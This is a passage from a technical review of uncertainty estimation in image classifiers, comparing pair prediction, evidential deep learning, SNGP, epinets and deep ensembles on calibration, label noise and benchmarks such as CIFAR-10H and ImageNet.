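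EDL practically stopped distinguishing between classes once there were 30 of them. Its reported variance of 0.031 is the value for a network with no evidence at all, and its KL divergence of about 2.35 is close to that of a uniform prediction. Scrambling the pixels as well changed almost nothing in either figure, presumably because the predictions were already nearly uniform. The loss minimum partly explains this. At that minimum, if the largest of the three sub-classes had its average share of 61% of the labels, it would get a probability of only about 0.08.

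### Predicting pairs of labels

Johnson and colleagues ran this comparison to test a method of their own, which learns from two labels of the same image together. Its output is a 10 × 10 table of probabilities for the labels that two randomly chosen annotators would give. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability in the cell for the two observed labels. Adding up a row of the table gives the ordinary prediction P(y) for class y, and the variance is

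variance = P(y, y) − P(y)²,

where P(y, y) is the probability that both annotators choose y.

This works because the two annotators label independently. Within a group of images that the model treats alike, the chance that both choose y is the average of the squared true probability of y. Subtracting the square of the average true probability leaves its variance, which second-order calibration requires. For the biased coins, this gives 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

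The title *Experts Don't Cheat* refers to another way of seeing this, in which the model is given one label before it predicts the other. The more the first label improves the prediction, the less the model had learned about the label probabilities. For example, if a model has learned that a coin is fair, seeing one toss doesn't change its prediction for the next. If it has learned that the coin is biased but not which way, a first toss of heads raises its probability of heads on the next toss from 0.50 to 0.82.

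It is a theorem that a model is calibrated on pairs if and only if the prediction and variance derived from it are second-order calibrated. This does not guarantee that training will produce a calibrated model. Some networks overfitted the small dataset and produced tables with negative variances, which calibrated predictions never have. Johnson and colleagues added a penalty that discourages such tables.

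They tested two versions. One uses the ordinary Wide ResNet, and the other adds SNGP's constrained layers and random features but ignores its covariance.

| Data | Pair prediction, ordinary network | Pair prediction, SNGP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.018 (0.052 / 0.068) | 0.009 (0.054 / 0.052) |
| Extra classes | 0.010 (0.029 / 0.037) | 0.009 (0.032 / 0.028) |
| Scrambled | 0.056 (0.252 / 0.303) | 0.029 (0.280 / 0.286) |
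| Both changes | 0.022 (0.134 / 0.154) | 0.011 (0.153 / 0.150) |

With the SNGP layers, the variance stayed close to the squared error on all four versions of the data, including the scrambled images, where every other method that predicts a variance gave one that was far too low. Accuracy on the original images was 94.9%, the same as for ordinary SNGP. With the ordinary network, the variance still understated the error by 13% to 24%.

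All the methods had access to the same labels, but only the pair predictor used the fact that two labels belonged to the same image. The result is strong evidence that this information matters, but weaker evidence of how the four methods rank. The pair predictor can't replace them when each image has only one label. It is also harder to use with many classes because its table grows with the square of their number, so 1,000 classes need about 500,000 distinct probabilities.

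If a pair predictor is calibrated, its estimated variance also limits how often its predicted probabilities are far from the true ones. By Chebyshev's inequality, when the estimated variance for a class is 0.002, the true probability is within √(0.002 / 0.05) = 0.2 of the prediction for at least 95% of images with that variance.

For two-class problems, Johnson and colleagues extend the guarantee to models that are not calibrated, using held-out inputs with two labels each. If q is the predicted probability of class 1 and y₁ and y₂ are the two labels, coded as 1 or 0, then the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) equals the squared error of q on average, because the labels are independent. For example, suppose a model predicts 50% for the biased coins with a variance of 0.01. Two tosses of one coin agree 82% of the time, so the product averages 0.25 × (0.82 − 0.18) = 0.16. This squared error is 16 times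 the reported variance, so the intervals must be four times as wide. With only one label per input, an interval that is valid without assumptions must include 0 or 1 nearly all the time, which makes it almost useless.

The method has been harder to calibrate when the output is text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π, then sampled new statements from it. They divided each statement's probability by its probability after the model had seen the same statement as the first answer. For a calibrated model, this ratio never exceeds 1, and the share of false statements is at most one minus the average ratio. That bound usually held, and filtering by the ratio removed false statements at least as well as common alternatives. But some ratios exceeded 1, and a few malformed statements had ratios of 10,000 or more.

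*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends pair prediction to regression, where the predicted correlation between two answers to the same input measures epistemic uncertainty. It also concludes that such a model can estimate only the total uncertainty if it is trained on one answer per input.

### How far the comparison reaches

The test set is 5,000 tiny images in ten classes, and every method used the same base network. The standard deviations measure variation between training runs on this fixed test set, so they exclude the uncertainty from having only 5,000 images. The only version of EDL tested uses the log-form loss and a full penalty. A smaller penalty would have reduced its ECE-1, but the search over training settings could not find this improvement.

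Johnson and colleagues were also promoting their own method. They gave the competing methods an equally large search, which many comparisons do not do, but left the constants that control the variance at their defaults. The finding that ensembles, SNGP and epinets produce too little variance therefore applies to these configurations. A larger prior scale, for instance, would raise the epinet's variance but would not make it respond to underfitting.

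Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison. In the closest experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight networks and an epinet on CIFAR-10 and scored them on half of CIFAR-10H. They copied the training settings of the plain network, so this check is not fully independent. The accuracies fell in the same order, with 93.2% for the ensemble, 91.2% for a single network and 90.0% for the epinet.

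The measure of aleatoric uncertainty, used instead of ECE-2, was the gap between the label entropy a model predicts for a group of images and the entropy of the annotators' labels. The ensemble and the epinet performed about equally, with errors of 0.308 and 0.307. Both errors are high, because the annotators' entropy averages only 0.17, so a model that always predicted zero entropy should have an average error of about 0.17 by this definition.

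In the same experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues tested how much additional labels reduce the error. They sorted images into 100 groups by a single trained network's predicted class and confidence, then used extra labels on 5,000 images to learn how the label distributions vary within each group. With two labels per image the error was 0.307, the same as for the ensemble. It fell to 0.158 with five labels, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. Two labels are enough to determine a variance, as in ECE-2, but entropy depends on finer details of the distribution.

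They also trained networks directly on several labels per image, which is pair prediction when there are two. They used FER+, a set of about 36,000 small photographs of faces in which ten annotators per image named the emotion. People disagree far more about these images than about those in CIFAR-10H, with an average entropy of 0.6. Training on pairs reduced the error from 0.615 to 0.418, so the benefit is not limited to CIFAR-10H. Adjusting an already trained network with the same number of labels gave a lower error of 0.349, although the two approaches group the images differently.

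### Size and order

Variances can rank images correctly even when their size is wrong. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tests the ranking for fourteen methods, including an evidential one, a deep ensemble and SNGP, on CIFAR-10H and other datasets with repeated labels. The target is the regret, the part of a model's expected loss that it could avoid by knowing the true probabilities. When the loss is the squared error, the regret is the squared error between predicted and true probabilities, which ECE-2 also uses.

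The test discards the images with the highest reported uncertainty first and tracks the average regret of those that remain. The score is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. Multiplying every variance by ten would greatly change ECE-2 but leave this score unchanged. The constant variance that gets a near-perfect ECE-2 would score about 1 on this test, so a good result on one test implies little about the other.

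Hoarau measures the size of the variance from single labels, on CIFAR-10 split into ten yes-or-no problems such as "cat or not". Monte Carlo dropout and the closely related DropConnect did well, and random forests did worst. His criterion can miss an error that all the members of a model share, as in the simulation with fast waves. The experiment included deep ensembles but not EDL, SNGP or epinets.

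Ciosek and colleagues used a simulated clinic to show why the size of uncertainty estimates matters as well as their order. The clinic could refer borderline patients to a panel of specialists at a fixed cost. Some of these patients were truly ambiguous, and others belonged to a hidden subtype that the panel would recognise. The uncorrected model ranked the patients correctly but understated the variance of the hidden group. As a result, when the clinic required a modest expected gain before referring anyone, it referred nobody from that group.

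Their remedy, second-order Platt scaling, can correct any two-class model that outputs a mean and a variance. It needs a set of inputs with two labels each. It adds a little random noise to the model's mean and variance, then fits two polynomials in those two numbers. One predicts the first label, and its value becomes the corrected mean. The other predicts the product of the two labels, which is 1 only when both are 1. Subtracting the square of the corrected mean from this second prediction gives the corrected variance, by the same reasoning as in pair prediction.

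The noise is needed because the true frequency could otherwise jump arbitrarily between neighbouring outputs, and no amount of data would guarantee a good estimate. The noise smooths these jumps enough for polynomials to approximate the frequency. Ciosek and colleagues prove that with n pairs, the expected calibration error after correction is at most of order (log n)^1.5 / √n, and that no procedure can estimate the calibration error with a guaranteed accuracy better than order 1/√n. Their estimator has the same upper bound as the correction, so apart from the logarithm its worst-case error is as small as possible, which is what "minimax" in the paper's title means.

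In one experiment, the variance of an ensemble of 20 networks trained on only 24 examples had a correlation of 0.10 with the true variance of the label probabilities. Correction with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

A test on real labels used 300 items about the weather, each with 20 votes on its sentiment. The task was to find items on which two new annotators would disagree. The top 5% of items ranked by the corrected scores had 46.4 disagreements per 100, compared with 30.9 when only the mean was corrected and 49.8 for the best possible ranking. However, Ciosek and colleagues constructed the model's scores so that neither the mean nor the variance was informative by itself. The test therefore shows that the correction can matter, but it doesn't measure how much a trained network would gain.

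They did not apply the method to EDL, SNGP or an epinet, and it would have to be extended to ten classes for CIFAR-10H. The CIFAR-10H figures also suggest that a correction has to be relearned whenever the data change. The ensemble's average variance would have to be multiplied by 3.8 to match its squared error on the original images, and by about 10 on the scrambled ones. For SNGP, the factors are about 10 and 20.

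## Accuracy and calibration after training on wrong labels

When training labels are corrupted and test labels are clean, a network that perfectly learns the corrupted label distribution is underconfident. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, for example, its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 60%, so its top-label ECE is 0.40.

A network that instead learns the wrong labels of particular images makes confident mistakes. Wrong labels can therefore cause underconfidence or overconfidence, depending partly on when training stops.

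*ProSelfLC* (2022) reports the underconfident stage in networks trained with symmetric noise. Before they began to fit the wrong labels, their accuracy was far above their confidence, and the gap was larger at 40% noise than at 20%. The gap peaked when the networks began to fit those labels, after about 21,000 training steps.

Wrong labels in the data used to measure calibration cause a separate problem, which *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) addresses for symmetric noise. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong and the true accuracy in a bin is A, the measured accuracy with K classes is

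(1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A) / (K − 1).

With ten classes and 40% noise, a true accuracy of 0.90 appears as 0.54, so a well-calibrated model looks badly overconfident. Solving the equation for A corrects this using only the noise rate, not a list of the wrong labels. But human labeling errors cluster on particular images, so applying a single noise rate to every bin would be inaccurate.

### How networks memorise wrong labels

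In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first the network predicted the true class for many mislabelled training images, but it later memorised the wrong labels.

The log-loss explains both stages. At each step, an image changes its class scores in proportion to the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Early in training, these differences are similar in size for all images, so the correctly labelled majority determines what the network learns.

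Suppose the network gives the true class 60% on every image. Each correctly labelled image pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.4, and each mislabelled one pushes it down with a strength of 0.6. Since 60% of the labels are correct and 40% are wrong, the pushes cancel (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6), and the network cannot reduce the loss any further using features common to all cats. But a large network has enough capacity to reduce it further using details specific to single images.

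Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved that the same two stages occur in a linear classifier separating two narrow clouds of points, so memorisation does not depend on having many layers. Their proof requires nearly as many input dimensions as training examples. For instance, if 20% of the labels are wrong, the ratio of dimensions to examples must be between 0.8 and 1.

Training on wrong labels can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, ordinary training reaches 8.8% accuracy, according to results collected by Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels*. At this noise level, the correct label is still far more common than any single wrong one, at 20% against 0.8%, so a learner that recovered the label distribution would classify every image correctly.

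### What averaging can remove

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same wrong labels. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, give a formula for what averaging E such models achieves:

ensemble error = shared error + (single-model error − shared error) / E.

The shared error is the average product of two members' errors on the same input. If each model has an error of 0.10 and the shared error is 0.06, an ensemble of five has an error of 0.068, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.06.

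The formula comes from a simplified model that predicts numbers and uses squared error, but the same reasoning applies to wrong class labels. Memorising a wrong label distorts a network's predictions for similar test images, and the distortion differs from network to network. Averaging the networks' predictions reduces the part of the distortion that differs, but it cannot restore the correct label of a training image if every network has memorised the wrong one.

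Reducing the variation between members also does not change what they learn on average. *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) splits an ensemble's error, measured against the noisy label distribution, into bias and variance. Low bias is then a warning sign because it means the average prediction fits the noise.

*Using Under-trained Deep Ensembles to Learn Under Extreme Label Noise* (2020) reports good results from ensembles whose members stop training early, except when most inputs of a given type have the same wrong label. If 60% of truck pictures are labelled "automobile", for example, the networks learn the wrong class even early in training.

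Disagreement between ensemble members can help find wrong labels. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that ensemble predictions vary much more when labels are noisy, and uses this to estimate the noise level and identify mislabelled examples. A likely reason is that networks learn the same general patterns but fit the exceptions differently.

### HetSNGP: a noise model on top of SNGP

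In regression, a user can specify how noisy the data are by setting a noise variance. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) points out that standard classifiers have no such setting. A user who knows that the labels contain errors might therefore train the same Bayesian network as one who knows they are clean.

HetSNGP, which Fortuin, Collier and colleagues introduced in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, learns the noise from the data. It adds random noise to SNGP's class scores f(x):

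u(x) = f(x) + d(x) × ε + V(x) ε′,

where ε and ε′ are lists of standard normal draws. A small extra layer computes d(x), which sets the amount of independent noise for each class, and V(x), a matrix that makes the noise of related classes move together. Two similar dog breeds can therefore share a high risk of confusion. In the model, the observed label is the class with the highest noisy score. In practice, a softmax replaces this rule so that the network can be trained by gradient descent, and the prediction averages the softmax over 5,000 draws.

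The noise term reduces the influence of wrong labels. Suppose the model scores cat 2 points above dog. If the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model gives dog a probability of 2.3%, and a wrong "dog" label produces a log-loss of 3.8. With a standard deviation of 4, dog gets 31% and the loss is 1.2. The network can therefore lower the loss from a wrong label by increasing the noise, while still ranking cat first.

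Far from the training data, SNGP's variance in f(x) is large, so the prediction is uncertain whatever the noise layer outputs. Near the data, that variance is small and most of the uncertainty comes from the noise layer. Fortuin and colleagues found that other ways of combining the two sources of uncertainty did not separate them reliably, because the noise layer tended to account for as much of the uncertainty as possible.

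One simulation arranged three classes in concentric circles, each with a different amount of label noise. A plain network reached 80.4% accuracy, SNGP 84.1%, a network with only the noise layer 85.3% and HetSNGP 86.6%. SNGP still reproduced the shape of the noisy labels, while both models with a noise layer recovered the circles.

The larger test used ImageNet, whose labels contain natural errors at an uncontrolled rate. The test labels come from the same process, so the results do not measure how well the models recover clean labels. The heteroscedastic network in the table has the noise layer but not SNGP.

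| Model | Accuracy, one model | ECE, one model | Accuracy, four models | ECE, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 75.9% | 0.033 | 77.9% | 0.017 |
| SNGP | 75.7% | 0.014 | 78.1% | 0.039 |
| Heteroscedastic network | 77.1% | 0.033 | 79.5% | 0.015 |
| HetSNGP | 76.9% | 0.033 | 79.7% | 0.028 |

The noise layer adds 1.2 percentage points to the accuracy of either single model, but it removes SNGP's advantage in calibration. Ensembling adds 2.0 to 2.8 points. The difference between the two best ensembles is too small to show which is better, since Fortuin and colleagues did not repeat the ensemble runs. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues had earlier found the same 79.5% for an ensemble of heteroscedastic networks, in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021).

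Ensembling roughly halved the plain network's ECE but almost tripled SNGP's. Averaging predictions usually lowers confidence while raising accuracy. This improves an overconfident network's calibration, but it probably made the already well-calibrated SNGP models underconfident. The SNGP ensemble still had a lower log-loss than a single SNGP model (0.851 against 0.947).

The noise layer does not always improve results. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, HetSNGP was only 0.2 points more accurate than SNGP, and its log-loss was worse, at 0.856 against 0.762. On ImageNet-21k, which has 21,843 classes, both models underfitted when predictions used the covariance, so Fortuin and colleagues used only the mean weights. They also dropped spectral normalisation. HetSNGP's advantage there, 47.7% against 46.8%, therefore comes from the noise layer and is weak evidence about SNGP's variance.

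### Does label noise raise only the aleatoric estimate?

If a method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, wrong labels should mainly raise its aleatoric estimate. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) tested this by shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels in steps of ten percentage points. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity. The methods were ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect and Flipout, which draws random weights.

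They calculated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in two ways. The entropy method takes the average entropy of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty. It subtracts that average from the entropy of the average prediction to get epistemic uncertainty. The Gaussian method trains each network to output a mean and a variance for every class score. It uses the average variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means as epistemic uncertainty.

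With the Gaussian method, label noise raised both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimates. The entropy method separated the two better. For an ensemble trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.93 with the loss of accuracy caused by label noise, compared with 0.31 for the epistemic estimate. On ImageNet, the two correlations were 0.999 and about 0.02. But in an ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained network, the epistemic estimate followed label noise closely, with a correlation of 0.985.

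A companion test varied the amount of training data and left the labels unchanged. The aleatoric estimate should have stayed constant, but on CIFAR-10 it rose as the training set grew.

De Jong and colleagues' summary score does not support their conclusion that ensembles with the entropy method separate the uncertainties best. The score averages the deviations from the four ideal correlations, so lower is better. Over the four datasets, Flipout scored 0.363 and ensembles 0.434. On CIFAR-10, ensembles were the worst of the four methods.

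The score also ignores the size of a change. An epistemic estimate that rises from 0.010 to 0.012 in step with the noise has a correlation of 1, even though the rise hardly matters. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a similar test of Bayesian networks, with 10% to 50% symmetric noise. It accounts for the size of the change by measuring the percentage rise in epistemic uncertainty for each percentage rise in aleatoric uncertainty.

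The epistemic estimate should rise somewhat with label noise, because a given number of labels determines a label frequency less precisely when more of them are wrong. With 100 labels, the standard error of that frequency is 0.03 if 10% are wrong and 0.049 if 40% are.

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) expected some rise of this kind. They changed between 1% and 75% of the labels in a simulated problem with two inputs, four classes and 6,000 training examples. For an ensemble of ten small networks, the aleatoric estimate rose with the noise, while the epistemic estimate stayed extremely low. A random forest's epistemic estimate rose slightly, but its aleatoric estimate remained moderate even at 75% noise.

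The ensemble's low epistemic estimate may be reasonable here. Each network had ten hidden units, or 74 parameters, so it could not memorise thousands of wrong labels. The 6,000 examples also determine such a small model quite well. The result does not extend to large image networks, which can memorise wrong labels.

### Evidential losses for corrupted labels

Standard EDL spreads probability over all the classes when labels conflict, whether the conflict comes from disagreement or corruption. Zong and colleagues nevertheless built a method for wrong labels on an evidential loss, which they call Dirichlet-based prediction calibration (DPC). It minimises

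log S − log α_y + (β / K) × KL( Dirichlet(α̃) ‖ Dirichlet(1, …, 1) ),

with β = 0.5. The fit term is the ordinary log-loss of the mean prediction, which Sensoy and colleagues considered but did not recommend. The important difference is the division of the penalty by the number of classes. Its weight is 0.05 with ten classes and 0.005 with 100, compared with 1 in standard EDL.

With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, directly minimising this loss with its lower penalty weight gives the correct class a probability of 0.51, while the full penalty would give 0.18. The correct class has a probability of 0.60 in the label distribution.

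DPC is also meant to remove the conflict before it reaches the loss. After a short warm-up, it computes each training image's margin, the score of the given label minus the highest other score. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the margins, keeps the labels of the high-margin group and treats the remaining images as unlabelled. DPC applies the evidential loss only to the labels it keeps.

The results on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise separate the contribution of the loss from that of the selection. The figures are test accuracies.

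| Training | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.8% | 37.3% | 8.8% |
| DPC without the evidential loss | 78.6% | 75.1% | 60.0% |
| Full DPC | 79.4% | 76.5% | 63.0% |

Most of the gain comes from selecting labels and learning from the unlabelled images. The evidential loss adds 0.8 to 3.0 points here and 0.1 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10. When Zong and colleagues added it to UniCon, another selection method, accuracy changed by −0.1 to +0.8 points.

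On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, DPC's confidence was closer to its accuracy than DivideMix's was. DivideMix, a similar method with a softmax output, was overconfident. This result supports DPC as a complete system, but it does not test standard EDL on wrong labels. That test also appears to be missing from the 2025 and 2026 successors.

### Soft labels as a substitute for wrong ones

In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) trained EDL and a five-member ensemble on the same label distributions. Some came from CIFAR-10H's annotators and represent their disagreement. Others came from another network's predictions or from label smoothing, which spreads a fixed share of the given label's probability over the other classes.

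With the ordinary log-loss, label smoothing that puts 95% of the target on the correct class gives the same expected loss as symmetric corruption that makes 5% of labels wrong. But smoothing gives no image a wrong label to memorise, so it isolates the effect of learning the noisy distribution. Each cell gives accuracy, then top-label ECE.

| Training labels | EDL | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H annotators | 85.0%, 0.095 | 87.0%, 0.043 |
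| CIFAR-10, network's predictions | 93.4%, 0.090 | 94.2%, 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% smoothing | 93.4%, 0.091 | 95.2%, 0.055 |
| CIFAR-100, network's predictions | 33.1%, 0.233 | 72.7%, 0.299 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% smoothing | 26.3%, 0.187 | 80.3%, 0.091 |

With ten classes, EDL is one to two points less accurate than the ensemble, but with 100 classes it is about 40 to 54 points less accurate. The loss puts more probability on absent classes as their number grows, and training can also stall where the evidence is zero. The experiment does not show which of these caused the larger gap.

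On CIFAR-10H, Monte Carlo dropout was better calibrated than the ensemble, with an ECE of 0.009, but 1.4 points less accurate. Wang and Chau's own classifier matched the ensemble's accuracy with an ECE of 0.029. Their classifier replaces each label distribution with a set of plausible ones and averages two outputs, one trained for the worst case in the set and one for the best. These ECE figures compare confidence with CIFAR-10's original labels, so they do not measure how well a model reproduces the annotators' votes.

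### Epinets and matched noise rates

No published experiment appears to train an epinet on deliberately corrupted labels. The closest evidence is from *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), which reports that on ImageNet-C, a set of blurred and otherwise degraded photographs, an epinet had about the same accuracy, calibration and log-loss as its base network. The epinet was much better only at predicting several labels jointly.

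An epinet would probably inherit wrong labels in a similar way. If the base network has memorised a wrong label, the epinet trains on the same label and learns to cancel its random prior at that input. Its predictions would then agree on the wrong class, with little variance.

The four methods have not been compared at the same corruption rates. Only deep ensembles have been tested across a wide range of rates, and those studies examined how the uncertainty estimates respond, not how well calibrated the predictions are against clean labels. The evidence for SNGP comes from the noisy circles and ImageNet's natural label errors, and the evidence for EDL comes from DPC, which filters the labels first. The closest to a matched comparison is Wang and Chau's test of EDL and an ensemble with equal label smoothing, but it does not cover memorisation of wrong labels.

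## What the standard benchmarks measure and whom they compare

Most published comparisons of these methods use standard training datasets with one label per image and do not vary label noise. They test whether the uncertainty estimates help with a task such as flagging wrong predictions or recognising unfamiliar images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is the broadest comparison, and includes EDL, SNGP and deep ensembles but not epinets. Osband and colleagues tested epinets against ensembles and SNGP, while *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* compares epinets with ensembles only. Hoarau tested ensembles on his own measure of calibration.

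| Benchmark | Which of the four methods | Data | Label noise | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mucsányi and colleagues | EDL, SNGP, ensembles of 5 | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | Annotator disagreement, in the test labels only | 13 tasks, including accuracy, top-label ECE and error detection |
| Osband and colleagues, synthetic data | Ensembles, epinet | Random two-class problems | Three noise settings, averaged together | Log-loss and joint log-loss |
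| Osband and colleagues, images | Ensembles of up to 100, epinet, SNGP (ImageNet only) | ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | None added | Accuracy, log-loss, joint log-loss |
| *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* | Ensembles of up to 30, epinet | Altered and unfamiliar images | None added | Accuracy, top-label ECE, joint log-loss |
| Hoarau | Ensembles | Simulated data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Added in one test, of random forests | Top-label ECE, epistemic calibration error |

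None of these benchmarks includes all four methods, so comparing an epinet with EDL on ImageNet means combining results from different networks, training settings and measures.

Two older projects influenced these tests. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) evaluated predictions on data that differ from the training data, before SNGP or the epinet existed. Mucsányi and colleagues call it one of the first benchmarks to show how fragile uncertainty estimates can be under such changes, but object that it looks at only one kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty Baselines (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) is a library of reference implementations. Osband and colleagues took their SNGP model from it, and Mucsányi and colleagues followed its training schedule for CIFAR-10.

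### Nineteen methods and thirteen tasks

Mucsányi and colleagues compared 19 methods. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with 18 of them, leaving out one that was unstable at that scale. The plain network reached 78.5% accuracy. For CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide ResNet from scratch with all 19, using the same architecture as Johnson and colleagues. They ran each method five times.

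Many of the tasks need a single uncertainty score per image. For a method that outputs a distribution over class probabilities, this score could be the distribution's variance, the entropy of its mean, or one minus the highest average probability. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen such scores for each of these methods and generally reported the best one for each task. Methods that don't output a distribution usually had only one score, so reporting the best score slightly favours ensembles, SNGP and EDL over the plain network.

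The results also depend on how the training settings were chosen. The search kept the settings that best separated right from wrong predictions on held-out images, so it did not directly select for accuracy or calibration.

Mucsányi and colleagues trained EDL with the squared-error form of the loss. They gave the penalty its recommended weight of 1 on CIFAR-10, but reduced the weight to 0.001 on ImageNet because the network could not learn at a weight of 1. The penalty was too large there because it grows with the number of classes. If a network gives one class 95% and puts no evidence on any other, but the label is a different class, the unweighted penalty is about 25 with ten classes and about 3,000 with 1,000, while the squared error can never exceed 2. A weight of 0.001 reduces the ImageNet penalty to about 3, roughly an eighth of the CIFAR-10 penalty, so the two datasets test quite different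 versions of EDL.

### Detecting errors and avoiding them

The AUROC measures error detection. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. On ImageNet, most methods were within 0.014 of the plain network, but EDL and PostNet, a related evidential method, did considerably better.

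However, EDL was also less accurate, and its advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods at similar accuracy. A model can get a higher AUROC by making more mistakes. Suppose one model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. It gives high uncertainty to ten of its 20 mistakes and the same low uncertainty to everything else, so its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Another model differs only in making 20 more mistakes, and it gives those 20 high uncertainty. Its AUROC is 0.875, although its accuracy is 60%.

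If both models abstain when their uncertainty is high, the more accurate model classifies 90 images and gets 89% of them right. The other model has the better AUROC, but it classifies only 70 images and gets 86% of them right.

A measure of abstention accounts for this drawback. It averages the accuracy on the remaining images as the model abstains on a growing share of them, starting with the most uncertain. On ImageNet, every method scored above 0.91 except the Mahalanobis method, a specialised detector of unusual images. Few methods beat the plain network, and EDL no longer led. On CIFAR-10, every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.99, so the scores barely distinguish them.

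Top-label ECE gave yet another ranking. On ImageNet, temperature scaling and a Laplace approximation of the last layer detected errors only as well as the plain network, but their ECE was far better. Both set their constants using held-out labelled images, while EDL, SNGP and the ensemble did not. A fair test of calibration would give every method that extra step.

Mild corruption of the ImageNet images improved EDL's ECE. This may not be a sign of robustness, because an underconfident model would be expected to improve in the same way. For example, if a model's confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 75%, losing ten points of accuracy while its confidence stays the same narrows the gap from 15 points to 5. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of corruption made the plain network's calibration much worse.

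### Aleatoric and epistemic estimates that move together

The benchmark is named for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. To do this, Mucsányi and colleagues mainly used the entropy method, one of the two that de Jong and colleagues tested. Across ImageNet images, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that output a distribution. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve, or at least 0.88 in the NeurIPS version of the paper.

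Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rare in ImageNet and a network learns less about rare kinds of image. But the correlation between the annotators' actual disagreement and the models' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45, and the correlation between the plain network's entropy and the Mahalanobis score was only 0.15. Correlations of 0.78 or more are therefore not an unavoidable result of the data.

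For EDL, the reason is in the formulas. If the network has evidence for only one class, the Dirichlet sum S determines both estimates, and both fall as S grows. In one test on CIFAR-10, their correlation was 0.9993.

This finding is compatible with that of de Jong and colleagues, who found that label noise mainly changed the aleatoric estimate in ensembles trained from scratch. They compared models trained at different noise levels, while Mucsányi and colleagues compared images within one model. An estimate's average can change with the source of uncertainty it is meant to measure even if the two estimates rank individual images almost identically.

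Mucsányi and colleagues also trained the methods on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the test images. The last column is the variance of the class probabilities, summed over the ten classes.

| Method | Aleatoric, 10% of data | Aleatoric, all data | Epistemic, 10% of data | Epistemic, all data | Variance, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.235 | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
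| SNGP | 0.201 | 0.058 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.0002 |
| EDL | 1.701 | 0.716 | 0.296 | 0.083 | 0.011 |

The aleatoric estimates fell by more than half as training images were added, although they should stay constant because more images do not make the labels less random. With all the data, EDL's estimate was far above the average entropy of CIFAR-10H's annotators, about 0.17, while those of SNGP and the ensemble were below it. The full penalty explains much of EDL's excess. A network trained on one label per image can memorise that label without any exposure to the annotators' disagreement, which makes the low values for SNGP and the ensemble less surprising.

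SNGP's variance was less than a hundredth of the ensemble's and far below the 0.005 that Johnson and colleagues measured. A likely cause is that this version omits the weights pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) from the covariance, so every training image counts as strong evidence. None of the thirteen tasks would penalize such a small variance, because they score only the predictions or the order of the uncertainty scores. Unlike ECE-2, they don't compare the variance with the actual squared error.

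Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well each method's uncertainty scores rank images by the model's error, which they measured as the KL divergence between the annotators' distribution and the model's central prediction. On ImageNet, the scores of most methods had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with this error. But where all annotators agree, the error is the log-loss, so a method does well if it assigns high uncertainty to its mistakes, even if it can't distinguish ambiguity in the image from the model's lack of knowledge.

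Predicting which images people disagree about was harder, and no method stood out. Almost every method's score had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of the annotators' labels on ImageNet. The maximum possible correlation is below 1 because many images are tied at zero entropy, but nobody knows how far below.

### Different rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

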